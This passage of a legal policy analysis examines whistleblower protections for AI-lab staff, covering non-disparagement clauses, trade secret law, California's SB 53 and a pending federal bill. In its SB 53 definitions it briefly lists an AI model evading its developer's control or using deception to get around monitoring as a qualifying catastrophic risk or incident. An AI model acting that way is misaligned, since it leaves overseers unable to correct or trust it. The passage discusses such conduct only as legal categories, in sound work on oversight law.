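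Neither statement changed existing contracts. An engineer who signed the old terms still may not criticize Google while she works there. After she leaves, the ban still applies, and she has only an executive's assurance that Google won't enforce it. An engineer hired on the new terms may criticize the company only after leaving. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees told *The Washington Post* that Google should remove the clause from existing contracts too. They have good reason to want this in writing, because Google's management could change its mind.

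British law already limits the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A worker makes one by giving information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health or safety, whether or not that danger breaks a law. A tester in London who reported the bioweapons result to her employer or to the right regulator would therefore have a much stronger defence against a contract claim than her colleague in San Francisco. She would have to meet stricter conditions if she went to the press.

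Liguori objected to Google's military contracts mainly on moral grounds, and an opinion that a company shouldn't do lawful work for an army isn't information about a crime or a danger to safety. Section 43J would protect her if she added facts that showed such a crime or danger and met the conditions for telling the public. Otherwise the clause could still apply to her, unless a court rejected the lifelong ban for another reason.

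*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee as saying that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair to Google, whose lawyers could have reused broad wording. But an employee who fears losing her career has to decide whether to speak without knowing why the clause is there. Liguori told the BBC that people were frightened of retaliation.

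### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can restrict an employee even if she has never signed an NDA. LawAI describes a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A model's weights and training methods usually qualify. The tester's results might too, because a competitor would like to see them. A person who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even a criminal charge.

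Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade secret law for some disclosures. The whistleblower must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law."

If the tester sends her results confidentially to a government agency, she meets the first condition but not the second, since releasing the model was legal. If she also suspects that the company lied to its investors about the tests, she can send the agency what it needs to investigate. She has no immunity in either case if she sends the results to a newspaper. The immunity covers only trade secret claims, so a company might still sue her for breaking an NDA, and she would again have to make a public policy argument.

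Companies have a strong interest in secrecy. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. LawAI argues that developers would also invest less in research if competitors could quickly get every breakthrough. The public shares part of this interest, because a stolen model could be as dangerous as a carelessly released one.

But an employee can usually give a warning without revealing any of this. The tester could explain in two pages which model she tested, what kind of weapon it helped with and how easily its safeguards failed, without including any weights or training code. Sharing her evidence is riskier. An official can't properly check her claim without seeing the prompts she used and the answers the model gave, and a terrorist would want those too.

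The best solution is to let an employee show officials evidence of a danger in confidence, and to have her leave out the hazardous details if she speaks publicly. Congress already allows employees to give officials trade secrets when they suspect a crime. Officials could protect those secrets just as well if the employee were reporting a danger that broke no law. Companies could object that "danger" is a vaguer word than "violation," so employees would send more material to the government and some of it would leak. Requiring the danger to be "substantial and specific" and setting up a secure office to receive reports would meet most of that objection.

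The need for secrecy doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because NDAs and trade secret law already protect confidential information. If a former employee tells damaging lies about the company, it can sue for defamation. The clause therefore adds only a restriction on honest criticism based on public facts. A company and a departing employee may both want to end a dispute quietly, and the employee may be happy to promise silence in return for extra money, especially if the company makes the same promise. That could justify a short-term clause, but not a lifelong one imposed as a condition of getting a job or keeping shares the employee has already earned.

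### Voiding the clause or forbidding it

A legislature that wants to stop contracts from silencing whistleblowers can void the clauses that do so, forbid employers to use them, or do both. Section 43J voids them. The whistleblower section of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act does much the same, because no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights it gives. LawAI thinks voiding the clauses is less controversial than banning them. Voiding them also works without a regulator, since an employee whose company sues her can rely on the statute in her defense.

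However, voiding a clause that bars disclosures mainly helps people who have already decided to speak. The words stay in the contract, where most readers will assume they are binding. The employer has little reason to remove them, because the worst that can happen is that a court ignores them. Section 43J had been in force for about 25 years when Kirsch signed a clause with no exception for protected disclosures.

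Under a ban, the employer can face a penalty even if nobody has tried to report anything. The SEC first enforced Rule 21F-17 in this way in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had kept from contacting it, but it fined KBR $130,000, and KBR changed the form.

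A ban has weaknesses too. It depends on an agency looking for bad contracts, and a fine of that size would be trivial for a frontier developer. A company may also comply by adding a sentence about whistleblowers to a long document that few people read. Congress tried a milder incentive in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Employers must mention the act's immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. If they don't, they can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

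A ban's wording can also determine whether it covers contracts. LawAI points out that some state laws forbid any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents whistleblowing but don't mention contracts. These laws probably wouldn't cover an NDA with one employee that wasn't part of a broader policy. SB 53 does forbid such contracts, and the pending federal bill would prevent employees from waiving their rights.

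A legislature would do best to use both remedies, since a ban helps employees who would never risk a lawsuit and voiding the clauses protects those who end up in one. But if the law covers only clauses that block protected disclosures, a company can add an exception for those disclosures and still prohibit all other criticism. An engineer who objects to lawful military work would still have to keep quiet. To let her speak, legislators would have to forbid lifelong non-disparagement clauses, or companies would have to drop them voluntarily, as the Right to Warn signatories asked them to do for criticism about risks.

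## What does California's SB 53 protect, and for whom?

SB 53 would probably protect the tester in San Francisco if she took her bioweapons result to California's Attorney General, provided that her employer had trained a large enough model to count as a frontier developer. She qualifies because of her job. The law would probably not protect a colleague who designs the chatbot's menus for reporting the same result, or an outside specialist whom the company had paid to run the test.

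SB 53 put its whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. It also created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in a different code, which sets out what developers must publish and report. Both matter to an employee because she can sometimes warn about a danger by reporting that the company broke the transparency act.

### Two groups of employees

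SB 53 gives the widest rights to "covered employees," those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. She may also report a breach of the transparency act. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals the danger or the breach.

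The company's other employees rely on section 1102.5, the general statute, which protects only reports that someone broke a law or regulation. SB 53 did not widen that section, but it created new legal duties, so more conduct now counts as a violation that employees can report.

This second route is useful because the law places several duties on developers. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Ignoring the framework now breaks the law, which partly closes a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within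 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, a programmer with no safety duties who learned that managers had skipped a promised test could report it to a government agency. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that employees can for the first time correct a company's statements about its safety framework, though only by going to the authorities.

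The programmer has no such route if the company is careless but honest. Suppose the company's framework allows a release with weak safeguards, and the company publishes the bioweapons result accurately but releases the model anyway. It may not have broken any rule, and in that case SB 53 would protect only covered employees who warned about the danger.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

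1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded some risks. A danger doesn't count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't count if the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1107.2, a fall in share value isn't property damage. If a runaway model's cyberattack destroyed $200 million of a hospital chain's equipment and cut the chain's market value by $2 billion, only the $200 million would count as property damage.

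A covered employee must also have reason to think that the catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks on its own would pose a catastrophic risk, but an employee might struggle to explain how it threatened public health or safety. The $1 billion figure may therefore help whistleblowers less than it seems to.

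The tester's warning meets both requirements fairly easily. Biological weapons are on the list, and a single release could injure far more than 50 people. The company would probably reply that the model had only repeated published research, so she should be ready to explain what it added. She would have to prove only that she had good grounds for seeing a real risk, not that anyone would die.

"Critical safety incident" is a separate term, and critics of the law have confused the two. It covers four events:

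1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

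The Labor Code uses this term only to identify covered employees, whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents. The term does not limit what they may report.

### Where a covered employee can take a report

A covered employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. She doesn't have to give the company a chance to respond first, whereas a worker in New York usually does. She can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

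Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asked whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The answer matters little, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority either way. Luskin, who studies AI policy at Princeton, also asked whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and the Institute for Law & AI is also unsure. Until a court decides, the tester would be safer writing to a federal agency than to her senator.

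A covered employee who warns the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law has no protection under section 1107.1, because the office is not on the list, even though it receives the companies' own incident reports. Inside the company, a report is protected only if the colleague who receives it has authority over the employee or is also a covered employee. An investigator in human resources may not meet either condition, so the tester would be safer also warning her manager or the head of safety.

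The law also doesn't protect an employee who goes to the public, even if the danger is imminent. This is SB 53's clearest difference from what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. If the Attorney General did nothing and the tester called a newspaper, she would have only the uncertain protections of the older law.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't request them. The Institute is therefore slightly too harsh when it criticizes the official channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality. But the Attorney General may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state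 agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law should also require it to consider the risk of revealing the employee's identity, which the list omits.

### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company can't use an NDA that predates the law against a report the law protects. A separate rule forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5.

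SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees. A tester who signed a severance agreement on her last day would still have been an employee when she signed it, but if she went to the Attorney General a month later, the company could argue that she was no longer covered. New York avoids this problem by expressly protecting former employees.

Every frontier developer must also tell its covered employees about their rights. It can do this by displaying a notice in its workplaces, giving new staff an equivalent notice and periodically sending one to remote workers. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure she acknowledges it. A company that had sent an employee this yearly notice would find it awkward to argue in court that she never had those rights.

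Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. If the tester reported that her managers had suppressed her result, the board should learn of it within about three months. That would be too late to stop a release planned for next week, but directors would find it hard to claim that nobody had told them.

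The Institute sees several weaknesses in this channel. The law does not define "reasonable," so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, whose duty is to the company. The law also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report. If only covered employees can use the channel, it will often be easy to guess who wrote a report about a biological-weapons test, so a company that sincerely wanted anonymous reports would open the channel to all its staff.

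An employee may use the channel if she "believes in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If a sincere employee with weak evidence followed the official procedure and lost her anonymity, her employer could lawfully dismiss her for the report. The legislature could fix this by using the good-faith standard for both reporting and protection.

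### What the tester could win

Suppose the company fires the tester after she goes to the Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't explicitly say that she may sue, but it sets rules for "a civil action brought pursuant to this section." Legal commentary, including Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) and the National Law Review, interprets this as giving covered employees a right to sue. Under the rest of the act, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

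SB 53 uses the two-step contributing-factor test, and adds that the company's reasons for firing an employee must be "legitimate" and "independent." The provision is carelessly drafted. Read literally, it requires the employee to prove that an activity the section *forbids* contributed to her punishment, but the legislature must have meant her report. The second half of the statute's sentence correctly refers to activities the section protects, so a judge should easily understand what the legislature meant.

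A lawsuit can take years, so the rules on injunctions may help a whistleblower more than the burden of proof does. She can ask a court for a temporary order, which might put her back in her job while the case goes on. To get one, she only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force even if the company appeals, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated to her claim.

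If an employee wins her case, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. Luskin objects that the section doesn't mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and sets no deadline for suing. It also lets employers require private arbitration, which the pending federal bill would prohibit. The Institute is less concerned and assumes that a successful employee would receive damages. That is probably right, but a company with expensive lawyers could make her spend a long time proving it.

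SB 53 may also have strengthened the tester's claim under the judge-made rule against firings that violate public policy, because it forbids developers to punish covered employees for this kind of warning. An outside contractor could try the same argument, but the company would reply that the legislature deliberately left contractors out.

The fines for retaliation are much weaker, so the threat of a lawsuit will have to provide most of the deterrence. A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or ignores its own framework can owe up to $1 million for each violation. That cap doesn't apply to retaliation. For that, the Institute looks to the Labor Code's general penalty of up to $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A company could therefore face a fine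 100 times as large for misleading the public about a test as for firing the employee who revealed it. Even the $10,000 penalty may not apply in every case, because it is in section 1102.5 and the new sections don't repeat it.

### How the protection narrowed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to protect more people in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have covered employees, corporate officers, and the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of "critical harm." They could have reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm even if the company was obeying every law. This protection would have applied to reports about any AI model, including those too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

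When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the working group that Newsom had appointed after the veto was still writing its report. By the spring, the bill had two main parts, protection for AI whistleblowers and a plan for public computing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener added the transparency rules over the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that version, dated July 8, in a document with the same title as its later analysis. That version still protected every employee of a large developer. It also forbade contracts that would silence outside firms working on catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff, but the committee's summary of this clause doesn't mention retaliation against them.

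The legislature made the decisive changes in early September. It took out the outside firms and limited reports about lawful dangers to covered employees.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a lawful danger | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical harm | All employees, plus outside firms working on catastrophic risk and their staff | Covered employees only |
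| Minimum harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage in some cases, or something comparably grave | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How the harm arises | No single-incident rule | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Officials who could receive the report | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General or a federal authority | Attorney General or a federal authority |

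For most people who work on frontier models, the September changes removed the right to report a danger that doesn't break the law. The final law is broader in some respects, because it has a lower casualty threshold than the July text and allows reports to federal authorities, which SB 1047's whistleblower clause did not.

The changes came so late that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee. Each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each at the September 11 hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's analysis for that hearing listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, but it didn't list the change from all employees to covered employees.

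It isn't clear who asked for that change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer, and Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Anthropic gave what Wiener's spokesman called technical assistance and later wrote a letter supporting the bill, in which it praised the "clear whistleblower protections." The part of the letter that the committee quotes contains no request for narrower ones.

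The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to having any AI whistleblower law. They argued that existing law was enough, that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion, and that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. The last point is reasonable, but the groups overstated what existing law covers. They wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health, but that act is about fraud. They also cited a state law on unsafe working conditions, which would do little for someone worried about an attack on the public.

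Some early supporters were disappointed that amendments narrowed the bill. Margaux Ewen runs the whistleblower program at the Signals Network, a nonprofit that has represented whistleblowers in prominent technology cases. She told the Public Press that the narrowing was concerning and threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. She thinks the broadest scope is always best, both for whistleblowers and for the people a technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy was also disappointed. The committee still listed both groups as supporters on September 11, but warned that some organizations might not have had time to react to the amendments.

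### Who is a covered employee?

The tester clearly qualifies, but many of her colleagues can't be sure that they do. The Institute explains that a court could read "responsible for" risk very broadly or very narrowly. Someone who protects the company's computers is in a sense responsible for the risk that thieves will steal a model's weights and cause property loss, which is a critical safety incident. A broad reading would therefore cover a large part of the staff, while a narrow one would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks.

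SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, which favors the broader reading. But an engineer has to decide whether to speak up before any court has ruled, and if she is wrong about whether her job is covered, she may lose it without any remedy under the new sections. An employee whose duties don't obviously include safety would be better protected if she could also report a violation of the transparency act, because section 1102.5 would then protect her whatever her job is.

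Contractors have less protection, because section 1102.5 doesn't cover them either. The Institute points out that developers often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other important, long-term roles. A contractor who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but a specialist at an independent testing firm almost certainly could not. That specialist may know more about a model's dangers than any of the developer's employees, and the developer can threaten to stop hiring her firm.

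### The limits on what she may report

A threshold of more than 50 victims is hard to defend. As the Institute observes, it implies that a danger likely to kill 49 people isn't serious enough to mention to the government. New York and Illinois have no such minimum. The number is also harder for an employee to apply than "substantial and specific danger," though it may look clearer, because nobody can calculate from a test result whether a future attack would injure 30 people or 3,000.

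Under the single-incident rule, the danger would qualify if a model helped one terrorist poison 200 people at a concert, but it might not if the model helped 20 different poisoners attack ten people each, although the number of victims is the same. The July text would have handled the second case somewhat better if the attacks belonged to one scheme or course of conduct.

The restriction on cyberattacks may matter more in practice. The list covers an attack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that attacks a hospital autonomously is included, but not one that does so under a criminal's close direction, however much damage it does. The July text had included models able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. An employee who finds that a model is an excellent tool for hackers may therefore have to wait for the company to break the transparency act before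 she can safely go to the authorities.

Luskin objects to SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and made people seriously ill. The law also does not apply when it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a military contract required secrecy about a model's failures, the company could argue that the contract overrides the tester's rights. The tester would reply that reporting to a federal authority doesn't conflict with a promise to the federal government, so she should probably report to a federal agency first.

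### Is the protection an illusion?

In December 2025 the Public Press concluded that SB 53's wording creates a "misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections." It also compared the law with others and marked employees as unprotected if they report a problem before harm occurs. If that were correct, SB 53 would be almost useless to the tester, who wants to prevent an attack.

Covered employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic *risk*, which by definition hasn't happened yet. The newspaper was wrong because it treated the four critical safety incidents, three of which require harm, as a list of what employees may report. That list determines which employees are covered. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak before the harm occurs, he said he thought it did so "before or after," which is right for covered employees. Luskin makes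 a similar mistake and omits the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

Rosenberg told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the standard, since the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, which is much less than proof. But she is right that the high threshold will discourage people, because an anxious employee reading the definition is more likely to notice the numbers than the words that qualify them.

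The Public Press also seems to have misread section 1107.2, taking the sentence about falling share prices as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover in court. The sentence concerns what counts as property damage under the definitions, not an employee's compensation. If a company canceled the tester's equity because of her report, she could argue that this was retaliation like any other.

The newspaper also exaggerated how much Californians lost when the governor vetoed SB 1047, writing that the bill would have broadly covered risks of serious harm and that SB 53 is weaker on every measure. Like SB 53, SB 1047 required a risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm, and it protected only those contractors who worked on such risks.

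The newspaper's complaint about who is protected is much stronger. It found that, unlike SB 53, federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors as well as employees. Under SB 53, most people at a frontier developer can't safely report a danger that breaks no law, and no outside tester can. The law does protect a small group of people, but it offers much less than the early drafts did.

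### The case for a narrow law

Gandhi defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that more people might misuse the law if too many had these rights, and he took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. The Institute criticizes the narrow scope but mentions another advantage of it. People responsible for handling safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. An office with few AI specialists could waste a lot of time on vague warnings from people who had only heard rumors.

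Neither the quality argument nor the trade secret argument justifies leaving out outside testers. They are experts and often know exactly what the safety team knows. The trade secret argument is also weakened by the fact that SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company, so a contractor who wrote to the Attorney General would not be publishing anything. The quality argument is stronger for leaving out ordinary employees, but the reasonable cause requirement already excludes rumors.

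The bill might have failed without the changes, but the evidence for this is thin. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and the Assembly privacy committee had approved the broader July version 10–0. Newsom's signature was less certain after his veto of SB 1047, but the objections that the committee quotes from his veto message concern that bill's focus on large models and its strict rules for them, not whistleblowers. The September amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits, so it is hard to tell how much the whistleblower changes helped the bill become law. Wiener may have known from private conversations that they were necessary, but from the public record it looks as though he could have kept more of the whistleblower protections.

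### The first year

Some guidance for companies published soon after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, could mislead employees. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, written for lawyers who advise developers, often refers to "employees" where the statute protects only covered employees. Its example is an engineer who notices that an AI system controlling a regional power grid could overload the transformers. SB 53 would protect her warning only if she worked for a frontier developer in a job that made her a covered employee, so an engineer at the power company would have to rely on a different law.

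Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers writing about companies' new duties, noted that California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for incident reports and was providing contact details in the meantime. This affected companies more than whistleblowers, who could already use the Attorney General's hotline.

Beginning January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may not contain much detail. It need not include warnings that employees gave only to their managers or to federal agencies, or reports that other staff made under section 1102.5,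 so a low total wouldn't prove that people were staying silent.

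## How do the federal bills, New York, Illinois and the European Union differ from California?

California's SB 53 doesn't protect outside contractors, or employees who design a chatbot's menus, if they report a finding about bioweapons. The main federal bill would protect both. New York and the European Union also protect many people whom California leaves out, and Illinois protects employees whatever their job, though the conditions differ.

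### Whom the federal bill would protect

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now before the U.S. Congress (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House), would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, and sets no compute threshold or minimum revenue. Its definition of artificial intelligence is also broad, and excludes little beyond common products that contain AI, such as word processors and map apps. An engineer at a power company could therefore use the bill to report that an AI system might overload the grid's transformers.

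An employee could report two kinds of problem under the bill. The first is an "AI security vulnerability," a lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means, even if nothing has been stolen yet. Technology counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art at the time. This is the only part of the bill limited to the most advanced systems, and it defines them by what they can do instead of how much computing power went into them.

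The other kind, an "AI violation," covers a breach of any federal law or regulation connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no minimum number of victims and no single-incident rule. A danger likely to kill 49 people would count, and so could a model that is very useful to human hackers.

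The tester could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. SB 53, by contrast, leaves unclear whether she could report to her senator. The bill doesn't limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal agencies, so California's Attorney General probably qualifies too. Inside the company, she could go to her supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act, which would include an investigator in human resources.

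SB 53 is better in some respects, because the federal bill creates no hotline or anonymous channel and wouldn't require companies to tell their staff about the bill's protections. But the bill contains no clause displacing state law, so a tester in San Francisco could use both.

The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and the word "lawful" could cause trouble. If the tester sends an agency results that count as trade secrets, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law, but releasing the model was legal, so the immunity doesn't cover her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains the same phrase, but people who use that law are reporting suspected fraud, so the immunity covers them. Congress could solve the problem by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

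### Deadlines and money

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

The bill's six-year deadline applies only to lawsuits, although Legal 500 describes it as the time whistleblowers have to file a claim. Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the procedure in the main aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days, and the bill sets no other deadline for them. On a literal reading, a tester who waited four months after her dismissal would be too late to complain, and without a complaint she couldn't sue. Congress should write a longer complaint deadline into the bill, because many people will hear only about the six years.

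The bill's deadlines for lawsuits are also confusing. It bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker learned the important facts, and never allows one after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean that a worker can sue until the later of the first two deadlines. They are probably right, since the ten-year limit would be pointless if every claim expired within six.

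Under the bill, a worker who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. Of these remedies, SB 53 mentions only the legal fees. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. For such an engineer, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $557,000 without equity and about $1.1 million with it.

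No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force a worker into private arbitration before she sought relief. The bill offers no reward for information, but Legal 500 notes that someone who exposes fraud against the government might still earn one under the False Claims Act.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The law for federal employees protects a report of a substantial and specific danger. Grassley's bill instead protects a report that somebody failed to respond appropriately to such a danger. In a July 2026 analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They write that no other federal whistleblower law has these words, so courts could need years to decide what an appropriate response is. Until then,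 a company could point to any measure it had taken, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

Sometimes the failure would be fairly clear. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the *New York Times* reported in late September that OpenAI staff had warned of lax supervision during model testing, but that executives put the release schedule first. If that account is right, an employee could plausibly call it a failure to respond. The tester's managers also released the model after she warned them. But if they had first added a filter that the safety team considered useless, the case could depend on the quality of the filter.

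Gitau and colleagues slightly overstate the burden when they say she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The bill protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would need only good grounds for thinking the filter inadequate.

The wording creates a worse problem, which they don't mention. When the tester first finds the result and tells her manager, nobody has yet failed to respond to it. On a literal reading, her first warning isn't about an AI violation, and the manager could fire her for it. A judge would probably try to avoid such a perverse outcome, but an employee shouldn't have to rely on that.

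Companies might argue that the words discourage reports about dangers a company is already fixing, but that is a weak reason to keep them, because an agency that received such a report in confidence could see that the company was dealing with the problem. Three of the July analysis's four writers also contributed to the August article by Sayidali and colleagues, which describes the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. That description would be accurate if Congress deleted the words.

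### The other proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, such as an employee of an independent organization that tests a developer's models under an unpaid partnership. Her own organization couldn't fire her for going to the government, because the bill applies to employers generally. But the developer doesn't employ her, so it could retaliate by ending the partnership or cutting off her access. The amendment would protect anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, and would forbid retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work through a contract.

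Grassley saw a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section he wrote with Senator Patrick Leahy. The two later complained that narrow readings by the Labor Department had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the workers in those cases worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

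The amendment may be too broad, since it would cover a business customer trying out an unreleased model under contract. It is also too narrow to address Sayidali and colleagues' concern about researchers who test AI systems without an invitation. A company can suspend these researchers' accounts under its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to cut someone off, so a rule protecting this group would be hard to write.

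Gitau and colleagues would add a phrase stating that back pay includes equity. They explain that courts have sometimes awarded lost stock options as damages but have little settled law to follow, and that in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a California court held that options aren't "wages." Sayidali and colleagues would instead add a sentence making it retaliation to take equity back. That would matter more to someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position than the first change, which would increase what a worker receives after winning.

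Under the amendments, an employer that withdrew or did not renew a foreign worker's visa petition because of a report would be retaliating. A worker who made a credible showing of this would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. That permission would help her more than a payment after she had left the country.

The federal bill covers only violations of federal law, but most American rules written specifically for frontier developers are state rules. A programmer in Texas who learned that her employer had broken California's transparency act might have no protection under either the federal bill or Texas law. Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. They also want to protect people who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

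Like Britain's section 43J, the bill would void a silencing clause but wouldn't punish a company for using one. The amendments would add a ban modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

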